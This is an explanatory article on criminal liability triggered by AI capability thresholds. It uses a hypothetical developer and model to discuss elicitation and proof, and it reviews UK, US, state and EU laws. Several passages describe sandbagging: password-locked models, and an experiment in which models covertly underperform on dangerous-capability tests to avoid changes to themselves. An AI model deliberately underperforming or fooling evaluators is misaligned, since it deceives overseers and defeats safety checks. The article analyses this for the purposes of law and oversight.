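# Criminal offences triggered by AI capability thresholds: developer self-testing, sandbagging and proof

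## What a capability threshold is and how a crime could depend on it

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers a duty, a ban or a penalty when an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches it. Such abilities include helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems and evading human control. Several AI companies already set their own thresholds in a safety framework, a published document in which the company lists its thresholds and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. Some lawmakers want to back limits on AI capabilities with prison sentences. A US bill provides for up to 20 years, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office, and a British MP has introduced a bill based on ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

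A prosecutor who relied on a capability threshold would have to show what a model can do. Most of the evidence comes from tests that the developer designs and runs, and the developer may also be the defendant.

Suppose a company called Larkfield has a new model, Heron, in a country where it is a crime to release a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Larkfield's security staff give Heron 100 hacking tasks, having decided in advance that a model with the forbidden ability would solve at least 50. Heron solves 46. The staff write up the result and Larkfield puts the model on sale. Four months later, a university group gives Heron better software tools and ten times as long to work on each task, and it solves 83 of the same 100.

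Whether Larkfield has committed a crime depends partly on why the first score was so low and partly on what a court will accept as proof.

### How a model gets its score

Larkfield's test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, meaning it tests whether a model can do something harmful. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for running such tests on language models, distinguishes dangerous capability from actual harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what its user wants and what filters screen its output.

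Larkfield's staff must first decide who would misuse Heron, against what, and with how much skill of their own. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment of 18 models, describes threats by the setting in which the model operates, the source of the attack and the ability that makes the attack possible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, has one tier for models that remove bottlenecks for small organisations planning cyberattacks. A higher tier covers models that find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems with no human involved. A tester who considers only the fully automatic attack could pass a model that makes a small criminal gang far more effective. Larkfield's statute mentions "well-defended" networks, and the staff must also decide whether a network with one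 neglected server counts as well-defended.

The staff can't test Heron by having it attack a real hospital, so they need substitute tasks. A common one is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must get into a server and find a hidden piece of text. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes such practical exercises from question-and-answer tests, and rates the exercises as invaluable for judging whether a model can create expert-level attacks. Question-and-answer tests are cheaper to run, but they only measure what a model knows about hacking, so a model that does well on them may still be unable to carry out an attack.

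Larkfield chooses the mix of tasks. If the staff replace ten moderately hard tasks with ten that no person or model has ever solved, Heron's score will probably fall even though Heron has not changed. Task choice can also raise a score. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently.

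Testers then try to bring out the best a model can do, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. This is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include giving the model a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. Elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used to train the model. The institute also describes it as "part science, part craft", which is a concern if a prison sentence might depend on the result.

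Safety training complicates elicitation because developers teach their models to refuse requests for help with crime, and a refusal looks like a failure even when the model could have done the task. Signatories to the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, therefore undertake to give their testers access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also undertake to elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the relevant attackers could.

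That second promise ties the effort to the threat. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that testers write down and register this link before they start, so that the effort follows from the attacker they have assumed. Developers do not always explain their effort this well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review, gave one developer 50% for justifying its elicitation. The company had written that it would "seek to equip the model" with suitable aids, which the reviewers read as an intent rather than a commitment. Testing that brings out less than the model can do, for whatever reason, is called under-elicitation.

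The staff then have to turn the results of many attempts into a number. The same model can fail a task and solve it an hour later. Suppose Heron has a one-in-ten chance of solving a certain task on any single try. Over ten independent tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. A tester who allows one try per task will usually record a failure, even though an attacker who can try ten times would probably succeed.

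Even a fair count leaves Heron's real success rate uncertain. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the usual 95% margin of error on Heron's 46 successes is 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100), or about ten percentage points either way. The real rate could be anywhere from roughly 36% to 56%, a range that includes Larkfield's threshold.

Finally, somebody compares the score with the threshold. The statute contains no number, so Larkfield's staff chose 50 as a proxy for "can break into well-defended computer networks". Another team might have chosen 40. OpenAI likewise treats its automated tests as proxies. It decides in advance what performance would suggest a new tier, but the determination also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy, an internal group of leaders recommends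 safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

Each of these choices can be defensible on its own, but in each case a low score gets Larkfield to market sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside auditors, calls this a structural conflict of interest and mentions internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet launch dates.

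### Why a score can come out too low

Heron's 46 could have come about in four quite different ways, and the number would look the same in all of them.

Perhaps a bug in the test software cut Heron's connection partway through some tasks and nobody noticed. This is an honest error, because the staff meant to measure the model properly and believed that they had. Criminal law mostly does not punish people for such errors. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a legal practitioners' guide to criminal liability for AI, explains that society typically reserves criminal punishment for deliberate conduct, with certain exceptions. A statute that punished gross carelessness might still apply to a company that never investigated why its runs had failed.

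Perhaps the staff knew how to test harder but stopped because testing takes time and money. The EU code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations; suppose Larkfield allowed four. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that too short a test can underestimate what real attackers would manage. Saving time and money is the hardest cause for the law to classify, because every test has to stop somewhere. Stopping is sensible when extra effort no longer raises the score, but it is harder to defend if an engineer warned that one more week would probably take Heron past 50 and a manager ended the testing anyway.

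Developer sandbagging is when a developer deliberately makes its model score below its real ability. It can do this crudely, by running the test with tools that its staff know to be poor, or more subtly, by training the model to fail. Researchers do the latter in experiments with a "password lock", which makes a model perform badly unless a secret string appears in the prompt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that bad actors may deliberately train models to defeat dangerous-capability evaluations. If Larkfield did so, the low score would not excuse it. Its efforts to hide Heron's ability would be strong evidence that somebody at the company knew of it, and if Larkfield sent the score to a regulator, it might face a separate charge of making a false statement.

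In model sandbagging, any deception comes from the model, which underperforms on a test when it could do better. This usually requires evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. One experiment in *Propensities Please* (2026) supplied a motive. The researchers instructed models to help as many users as possible, told them that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that prevented this, and concluded that the models should covertly underperform. A developer can also cause sandbagging by accident. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a shallow attempt to erase dangerous knowledge that leaves it hidden but intact.

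Heron cannot stand trial. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) points out that an AI is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. If Heron completely fooled its testers, nobody at Larkfield knew the truth, so nobody there could be guilty of an offence that requires knowledge. That changes if the staff saw signs of deliberate failure in Heron's working notes and released Heron anyway.

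These causes are difficult to tell apart from the outside. Sandbagging is a shortfall from the model's true ability, and *Propensities Please* notes that the true ability may be unknown. A court would probably learn more from the test plan, the budget, the logs of failed runs, and the messages between engineers and managers than from the score. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

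### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into elements. In the offence of receiving stolen goods, for example, the act is taking the goods and the circumstance is that they are stolen. The mental element, or *mens rea*, is what the defendant must have intended, known or disregarded to be guilty. Here, the receiver must know or believe that the goods are stolen. If a man buys a bicycle that he wrongly believes to be stolen, he has not received stolen goods, although in some legal systems he could be guilty of an attempt.

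In Larkfield's case, the act is the release of Heron, which nobody disputes. The circumstance is that Heron was above the capability threshold. The mental element concerns what Larkfield knew or suspected about that circumstance. If the law prohibited building such a model instead of releasing it, the act would take place during training, when the ability may not yet exist for anyone to test.

According to Just Security, most ordinary US criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly. The defendant must have known the facts that make the conduct criminal, but need not have known that it was unlawful. Larkfield's managers could therefore be convicted without ever having read the statute. But if they sincerely believed the test result of 46, they did not know that the model had reached the threshold, and the company can use its own test as a defence.

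A legislature can require recklessness instead of knowledge, which is a lower standard. Recklessness means going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk, and legal systems differ on whether the defendant must have been aware of the risk. Courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge when a defendant believes that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. The engineer's warning about one more week of testing would matter under either doctrine. Who received it would also matter. As Slabe explains, US law holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs for its benefit, while English law holds it responsible for what a senior manager does within the scope of their authority. A warning that never left the engineering team might therefore count against Larkfield in the US but not in England.

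In common-law countries, the prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Judges in England tell juries to convict only if they are sure. In a civil case, a claim need only be more likely true than not. Courts avoid putting a percentage on reasonable doubt, but a juror who thinks it only 70% likely that Heron was above the threshold should vote to acquit, even if the company's emails are incriminating.

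So the prosecution must prove Heron's ability, just as it would have to prove the theft of the bicycle. The university group's 83 is evidence of that ability, but Larkfield's lawyers could argue that the group's tools did not exist on the day of release, or that the group tested the model without the filters applied to the customers' version. They could also cite *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, which argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. If a statute forbids releasing a model that "can" break into networks but doesn't specify tools, time or money, the jury has to choose the configuration.

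The prosecution could reply that Heron had the ability all along and Larkfield failed to find it. OpenAI partly supports this reply by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. The reply seems the better argument if attackers could have assembled the same tools on release day, but a weak one if the tools took years to invent. High scores are also limited evidence, since OpenAI cautions that passing some of its evaluations does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. A prosecutor would do better to show Heron breaking into a well-defended network.

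Company frameworks handle doubt in the opposite way from a criminal court. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) records that the company tightened its security in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI stated that Astra met the threshold only on 1 September, after further tests. In a criminal court, the doubt that remained in August would have meant an acquittal, so a company's decision to treat a model as over the threshold does not by itself prove that the model was over it.

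Crossing a threshold also has different consequences under a company policy and a criminal statute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later, with stronger protections, because the company's policy allows release once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Under the statute in Larkfield's country, the release would have been the crime unless the legislature had written safeguards into the definition.

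Slabe proposes an offence that would not require proof of an AI system's capabilities. The prosecution would have to prove that a company's AI system caused serious harm, and the company would escape conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. This puts the burden of proving precautions on the company, which holds the evidence. But such an offence applies only after the harm has happened, whereas a capability threshold is meant to apply beforehand.

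Lawmakers can also base the threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Engineers can work out this total from the chips they used and how long the chips ran. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but it can be counted, whereas a court has to infer a model's ability from its performance in particular tests.

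## What the bills and laws say: offences, duties and who runs the test

Two bills from September 2026 would send people to prison for building AI models with forbidden abilities. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the US Congress on 23 September. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work, but each bill has its own definition, and the two differ a good deal.

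Neither bill is close to becoming law. The British government will not support Sobel's, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), although it is considering narrower measures on national security. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness of an issue. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the American bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. The bills are still worth reading because their drafters had to decide where to set the capability threshold and what a defendant must have known about it. The laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed mostly let developers set the threshold and punish breaches with civil fines.

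### Where the UK bill draws its line

The campaign group ControlAI says it wrote Sobel's bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The fullest version is ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The central definition in the bill as introduced, quoted in Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, matches the draft except that "capabilities" has become "capability". Other clauses may have changed between May and September.

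Under section 3 of the draft, a superintelligence system is an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition contains no score or benchmark and does not compare the system with people. Nobody could test for this ability directly, because a realistic test would require the system to try to overpower an army.

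The draft therefore relies on warning signs called precursor skills, which section 5 defines as capabilities in which greater proficiency suggests that a superintelligence system is near. The Home Secretary must list four of them in regulations: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.

A skill counts only if the model can exercise it independently. It still counts if people only supply access or carry out steps the model directs, but meaningful direction from a person makes it less independent. Heron, the hacking model in the Larkfield example, would have the skill if it could break into a hospital network on its own, but not if it only made a criminal gang much faster while the gang chose the targets and methods. The draft therefore largely leaves out uplift, which is how much better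 people do at a harmful task with a model than without it.

The draft's main offences depend more on a change in ability, a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, than on the set level of ability used in most safety frameworks. Under section 13(2), an improvement is material if a person with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase, given the evidence reasonably available at the time.

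Suppose Larkfield tested Heron halfway through its training and it solved 15 of the 100 hacking tasks. The finished Heron's score of 46 is below Larkfield's chosen threshold of 50, but most experts would call a rise from 15 to 46 meaningful. Larkfield could make the rise look smaller by testing the finished model less thoroughly, just as it could to stay below a fixed level. It could also retest the early version with better tools. If that version then solved 42 tasks, the rise to 46 would look small, even if Larkfield had tested the finished model thoroughly. The draft has no rule on which earlier version to use for comparison or whether both versions must have the same tools. Taken literally, it would also cover almost any capable model that a company trains from scratch, because every such model gets much better at something on the list at some point in its training.

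Lawyers would also argue over the phrase "reasonably available". A prosecutor would say it covers results a competent team could have produced in a few weeks, while the defence would limit it to results somebody had actually produced. The prosecutor's reading gives a company a reason to test properly, whereas under the defence's reading it would benefit from stopping early.

Section 13(3) lets the Home Secretary prescribe evaluation methods and thresholds, but a court must treat the results as evidence, not as conclusive proof. A score above or below the official threshold would not by itself settle whether Larkfield was guilty.

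The drafting also leaves "material" undefined for the development offence. Section 13(2) defines the word only "for the purposes of this section". Sections 7 and 8, which contain the development offence, also depend on a material improvement, but they refer to section 5, which does not define the word. A court would probably apply the expert test there too. A defendant facing life imprisonment would object, and could also argue that the test is too vague to justify punishment.

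### What a British developer would have to intend or risk

A person commits the development offence in section 7 by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence system or to facilitate its development. Work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill counts as facilitating. The prosecution could therefore prove that a team set out to make a model much better at breaking into networks unaided, without having to prove that a superintelligence system existed or was likely.

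This would apply to a security firm that trains a model to find security flaws in its clients' networks before criminals do. Section 7(3) rules out the defence that the work was meant to bring benefits. It also rules out reliance on voluntary codes and self-regulatory commitments, so a company that did such work on purpose could not defend itself by showing it had followed its own safety framework.

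Developers with no such purpose can commit the same offence recklessly. Section 8 requires a substantial risk that their work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence system. They must also have failed to give that risk due consideration, or gone ahead despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. English criminal courts normally require that a reckless defendant was aware of the risk, but under the draft a developer who never thought about it could be guilty. If Larkfield's managers ended Heron's tests early to avoid learning more, their ignorance would not protect them, provided that a reasonable developer would have continued testing.

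Section 8(2) presumes a substantial risk if the defendant's work resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one. Courts may limit the effect of such a presumption to protect the right to a fair trial. As drafted, though, the section would allow the prosecution to show that Heron had become much better at hacking and leave Larkfield to argue that this had little to do with superintelligence.

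The Home Secretary must also prescribe precautions for developers, including filtering out training data that would improve a precursor skill and ensuring that training does not reward it. Developers would also have to manage abilities that carry over to precursor skills, such as programming, because a model that finds bugs to repair can also find bugs to exploit. Under section 8(3), a company's disregard of a relevant precaution is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

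The required list of precautions doesn't include dangerous-capability evaluations, although the regulations could add them. The omission may be deliberate, because an inspector can check whether a company filtered its data by reading the filter's records, which is much easier than establishing what the finished model can do. Failing to take a prescribed precaution without a reasonable excuse is itself an offence, punishable by a fine. Parliament would have to correct section 20 of the draft, which mistakenly attaches the fine to section 13(7), the Home Secretary's duty to review the government's own risk assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

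Test results also bear on whether a developer was reckless, because the court must consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". The Larkfield engineer who predicted that one more week of testing would take Heron past 50 would be an important witness.

### Punishment, staff and self-reporting

An individual who commits the development offence faces up to life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must confiscate the model and normally order its destruction. The same penalties apply to anyone who intentionally deploys or operates a superintelligence system or intentionally pursues automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building better AI without a person approving each stage.

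Concealment carries a much lower maximum sentence. Under section 19, a person who gives false information or destroys records to hide relevant facts faces up to two years in prison. The section covers only information connected with the rules on computing resources and precautions, so it would not cover a false internal test report unless the regulations required the company to keep or submit such reports. An executive who believed an honest test would expose a crime punishable by life imprisonment might decide that concealment was worth the risk of two years. In serious cases, English prosecutors could charge perverting the course of justice, which also carries a maximum of life, but they would have to connect the false report with an investigation or likely proceedings.

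Employees could be guilty along with the company. Section 22 treats anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, as having committed it too. As a defence, the individual must show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior tester who suspected that Larkfield's tools were poor but kept quiet would find it hard to prove the last two. This gives staff a strong reason to object in writing. It might also deter careful people from working on dangerous-capability evaluations.

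The drafters saw that developers might be afraid to look for a forbidden ability. Section 23 requires the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidental results. To be protected, a company would have to show that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. Anyone who informs on another developer before becoming a suspect could also have their liability reduced.

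How well this would work depends on regulations that nobody has written. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the scheme, so a company that discovered an unexpected jump in ability during the fourth month might have no protection to claim.

### Who would run the tests in Britain

Section 25 would let the government test models itself. Inspectors could enter a company's premises, operate its AI systems and require its staff to help. Inspectors would not need to suspect a crime if the company already has duties under the rules on precautions. They could forbid the company to watch or record the evaluation, or to keep its content or detailed results. Refusing to cooperate without a reasonable excuse would carry up to two years in prison.

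Keeping the tasks secret would stop a developer from preparing a model for them, but it would not prevent every form of developer sandbagging. If Larkfield had fitted Heron with a password lock, Heron would do badly on the inspectors' tasks even if nobody at Larkfield had seen them. Inspectors might need to retrain the model to break the lock. The draft gives them power to "operate, test and interact with the system" but does not mention retraining, so a company could dispute whether they may retrain the model.

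Secret tests are also hard to use as evidence in a public trial. Larkfield's lawyers would ask for the inspectors' tasks, tools and logs to challenge the result, but section 25(7) allows the Home Secretary to disclose only general conclusions, in a form that does not reveal the methods. The draft has no procedure for a trial in which the main evidence is a test that the defendant may not examine.

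The emergency power in section 29 may be more practical. It lets the Home Secretary issue a direction on a reasonable belief that a precursor skill in a model "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security. The direction can halt an activity for up to six months, even if the developer has broken no rule, and can be renewed. Disobeying it is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years. Because the minister, rather than the jury, makes the uncertain judgment about the model's ability, the prosecution would only have to prove that the direction was valid and that the company ignored it. This is far easier than proving what the model could do.

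### The American bill

The US bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). One definition covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers systems that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors, had worded this differently a few weeks earlier in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary that preceded the bill. It included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. Under the second phrase, a company could not have relied on its model's score as shipped, because the prosecution could have pointed to what the model did after a few days of extra training or with better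 tools. Heron's rise from 46 to 83 in the university group's hands would have been direct evidence of this kind. Stan and Cappelletti both describe the introduced definition without the phrase about modification.

The bill also bans models well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that it lists six traits, each called a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" because it "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that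 displays any of the six, and use inside the company counts as deployment.

Some of these traits are very broad. Deceiving humans, for example, covers a model that bluffs well at poker. Schlangen mainly objects that models already in use have the listed traits. The sponsors' press release supports this objection, describing today's models as able to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and to "automate research to build smarter AI". A court would not treat a press release as proof of what a particular model can do. But if the sponsors are right about current models, the leading developers would be in breach as soon as the ban took effect, almost regardless of how carefully they had tested.

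Much could depend on the word "greatly" in the wording on research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. They would have less room to argue about "automate", which has no qualifier.

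The ban on possession could discourage testing. Before Larkfield tests Heron, its managers may not know that the model has a forbidden trait. Once a test reveals the trait, they knowingly possess a banned system. They can delete it, but any time they keep it before then counts against them. Without an exemption, an outside laboratory that held a copy for testing would be in a similar position. The sponsors' earlier summary described a gentler process, in which a federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

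According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Cappelletti reports a maximum of 20 years in prison "in some cases". The earlier summary compared this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties it described also covered attempts to get round the ban and included a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a firm or withdrawing its right to do business.

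The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide which models reach the public. It would pause work on all systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until the department had staff and rules. After that, Stan reports, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call. The department could therefore refuse a model because the developer's tests were unconvincing, whereas in a criminal trial the same weak tests would help the defendant.

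Casar has since argued for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. When asked how that would work, he pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term once and does not define it.

### Two proposals from 2024

Prison sentences were part of the American debate before these bills. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that sorted AI systems by level of concern and required permits from a new federal agency for the more dangerous ones. The bill, which was never enacted, included both criminal penalties and civil liability. A commenter on *rtfb on the new proposed caip ai bill* quoted its requirement for a plan to prevent "use, access and reverse engineering" in places without adequate AI safety laws, and complained that the bill otherwise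 treats America as the only country with real computers.

California came closer with SB 1047, which passed both houses in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol, test whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

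An early version of SB 1047 made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The offence would have been lying about the tests, which is narrower than punishing a dangerous model. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, but opponents warned that engineers could go to prison over honest mistakes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed the provision in August 2024 and left only civil penalties. These reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations, when a violation caused or imminently threatened serious harm.

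Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection applies to thresholds based on compute and cost, and a capability threshold would avoid it.

### Laws that hold developers to their own thresholds

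California's next attempt, SB 53, became law and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not ban dangerous models. A large developer is one that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer chooses those thresholds. Larkfield could lawfully set its hacking threshold at either 50 tasks or 90, as long as it published the choice.

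The provision most relevant to weak testing bans materially false or misleading statements. A developer may not make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make them about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

If Larkfield fitted Heron with a password lock and published the resulting score as a fair measure of the model's ability, it would clearly break this rule. Under-elicitation is a less clear case. The statement "Heron solved 46 of 100 tasks" would be true even if the test lasted four days and used poor tools, but it might mislead readers who assume a serious effort. The dispute would then be about whether Larkfield's staff believed, with good reason, that the effort was adequate. SB 53 also requires the developer to publish summaries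 of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part, and critics can check these.

The penalty is civil and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

New York's legislature at first went further, passing a RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing amendments that replaced the ban with duties modelled on California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it mainly requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for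 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor who compares Larkfield's test report with its framework will find that 46 is below 50 and that the paperwork is complete. One who reads the logs of failed runs might find the broken connection or the engineer's warning. An auditor would have to run the tests again with better tools to discover that Heron could have scored 83. That takes longer than checking compliance and requires different skills.

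### The European rules on weak tests

The EU's AI Act regulates the tests themselves more closely than the American state laws do. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to document attempts to make the models misbehave. Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they have met these duties.

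Under-elicitation and deception by the model both make a low score hard to trust. Signatories to the Code promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both risks, and the Code gives sandbagging as an example of deception. This is a duty of effort, so a signatory that tried hard and was still fooled by its model has kept its promise.

Companies still set their own risk tiers under the Code, but they must define them in terms of model capabilities and make them measurable. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their assessment, and the Code lists under-elicitation among those errors. If Larkfield knew that better tools often add 20 tasks to a score like Heron's, it could hardly treat 46 as safely below a limit of 50.

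Signatories also commit to using independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with random samples of its test outputs. A reader of those samples could notice if Heron gave up after two steps or if its connection kept dropping.

The Commission's legal powers back up the Code. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, supplies misleading information or refuses access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Negligence is easier to prove than recklessness because it requires only carelessness. No individual faces prison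 under these provisions.

### The texts compared

| Text and status | The line | Who measures | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (introduced September 2026; details from the May draft) | Ability to overpower state authorities; "material improvement" in listed skills | Expert opinion in court; government inspectors may run secret tests | Intention or recklessness | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of turnover |
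| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (introduced September 2026) | Beating humans in most domains; ability to destroy or disempower humanity; any of six traits | New federal department approves models before release | Recklessness is enough | 20 years in prison |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024, never enacted) | Levels of concern | New federal agency issues permits | Varied by offence | Prison for some offences |
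| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm from very large models | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Civil standard | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeat violations |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Thresholds that the developer sets | Developer | Civil standard; reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation |
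| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Thresholds that the developer sets | Developer | Civil standard | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Thresholds that the developer sets | Developer, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Civil standard | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; risk tiers that the developer sets | Developer and external evaluators; the Commission may also test | Intention or negligence | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

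## Court rulings on vagueness: is a capability line clear enough to punish?

A developer charged under one of these bills would probably challenge the wording of the offence before the evidence. In the US, a criminal law is void if people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts derive this rule, the vagueness doctrine, from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

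No court has yet applied the vagueness doctrine to an AI capability threshold. But courts have ruled on laws that made guilt depend on whether a fetus could survive, how similar two chemicals were, and how easily a rifle could be made to fire automatically. They upheld most of these laws, which suggests that they could also uphold a carefully drafted capability threshold, though some phrases in the current bills would be harder to defend.

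### The American test

In 1969 Richard Grayned joined a demonstration beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over its treatment of Black students. He was convicted under an ordinance against wilfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the US Supreme Court gave three objections to vague laws. They trap innocent people who had no fair warning, they leave police officers, judges and juries to make policy case by case, and, where they touch on free speech, they deter people from lawful conduct.

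The Court still upheld the noise ordinance, although it called the question close. It wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". The words "tends to disturb" troubled the Court, but it expected the Illinois courts to read them as covering only actual or imminent disruption, which people could judge by the effect on ordinary lessons.

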